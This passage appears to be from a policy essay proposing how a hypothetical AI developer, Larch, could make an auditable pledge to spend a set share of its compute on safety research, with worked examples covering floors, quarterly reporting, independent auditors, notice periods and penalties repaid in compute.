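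The model can also help decide which other use of compute should shrink. Anthropic's filing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan concludes from those figures that extra safety compute should come from capabilities research rather than from customers.

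### A pledge that outsiders could check

Larch originally promised: "We will devote 10% of our compute to safety." A version that an auditor could check might look like this:

| Part | Larch's commitment |
|---|---|
| Definition | Only research aimed at finding, understanding or reducing serious dangers from AI counts. Larch reports misuse filters and research with commercial uses on separate lines. |
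| Denominator | All compute used for research and training, including failed runs, in standardized chip-hours |
| Floor | Each year, 10% of that compute or the equivalent of 3,000 chips running all year, whichever is larger |
| Reporting period | Quarterly reports, with a minimum of 5% in every quarter |
| Auditor | An independent auditor with AAL-2 access, whom Larch can't dismiss on its own |
| Notice | 90 days' public notice before Larch lowers the floor or changes the definition |
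| Remedy | Larch provides 1.5 times any missing compute in the following year |

Larch could still relabel product work as safety research, but the definition makes this easier to catch. Larch would publish its rules and some examples before counting anything, and the auditor would check a random sample of projects. If Larch later changed the rules, it would also recalculate earlier years so that a new definition couldn't hide a cut. Research with commercial uses wouldn't count toward the floor, but Larch would report it on a separate line so that readers could still see it.

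Larch has 100,000 chips in all, of which 40,000 do research and training. Using research compute as the denominator means that safety's share doesn't fall just because Larch gains customers. The two parts of the floor protect safety research in different circumstances:

| Chips used for research | 10% of research chips | Absolute floor | What Larch owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
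| 40,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

If Larch committed only to a percentage, it could halve its safety research whenever it halved its other research. A fixed commitment of 3,000 chips would fall from 10% to 3% of the total as Larch's research chips grew from 30,000 to 100,000. Neither commitment covers salaries, so Larch could also set a minimum budget for pay and outside experts, much as plant owners set aside cash for decommissioning.

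To keep the floor from encouraging wasteful experiments, Larch could carry up to a fifth of the year's requirement into the next year, or give spare chip time to university researchers and count it toward the floor. It could also start with a lower percentage and raise it once it had enough safety researchers to use more.

The absolute floor raises a real secrecy concern, because a chip count and a percentage together would reveal the size of Larch's research program. The auditor could instead publish only whether Larch had met the floor. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that developers know how much compute they use to train each model but rarely publish it, and that outside estimates can be off by a factor of 30. Anthropic regards compute data as commercially sensitive but still published its 6% estimate.

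Larch could also publish an index that sets its first year of safety compute at 100. Outsiders could then see whether the amount was growing without learning how many chips Larch used. Rivals could still combine the index with safety's share of research compute to work out how fast the total was growing. If the index rose to 150 while the share fell from 12% to 10%, research compute must have grown by 80%.

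Quarterly reports are less timely than Dean and Larsen's two-week reports, but a single large training run affects them less. If research compute is the same in every quarter, Larch could give safety 14%, 12%, 8% and 6% of it and still average 10% for the year. The 5% minimum stops Larch from postponing nearly all safety research until after its next product launch.

The auditor shouldn't depend on Larch for its income. If six developers each paid $5 million a year into a common fund, it could spend $30 million a year on auditors that no single developer could fire. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. They propose an official "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work.

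Larch also needs to move chips quickly, for example to fix a security flaw or investigate a dangerous model. The notice requirement wouldn't prevent this, because it applies to changes in the pledge, not everyday decisions about chips. If research compute stayed steady, Larch could cut safety's share to 5% for a whole quarter and still meet the annual floor by averaging 11.7% in the other three. In an emergency, the pledge could let the board approve a lower share for 30 days if it told the auditor within two days. A permanent cut is different because staff, investors and regulators need time to object before a team breaks up. Reporters learned only after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team that the team had lacked compute.

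The remedy has to cost Larch more than it gains by falling short. Suppose Larch owes safety research 4,000 chips for a year and provides 3,200. The missing 800 chips amount to about 7 million chip-hours, worth $14 million at $2 each. A fine of $21 million exceeds that amount, but in a close race Larch might value those chip-hours at $6 each, or $42 million, and choose to pay the fine.

Repaying in compute works better because the penalty rises with the value of chips. Larch would owe 1,200 chips for the following year on top of that year's floor. If a chip is worth about as much to Larch in both years, Larch gains from cheating only when the chance of getting caught is less than two in three. Larch could make the debt enforceable by signing a contract with an outside research fund, which could sue if Larch didn't deliver the compute. If Larch isn't confident it can meet a 10% floor, it could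 promise 5% on the same terms.
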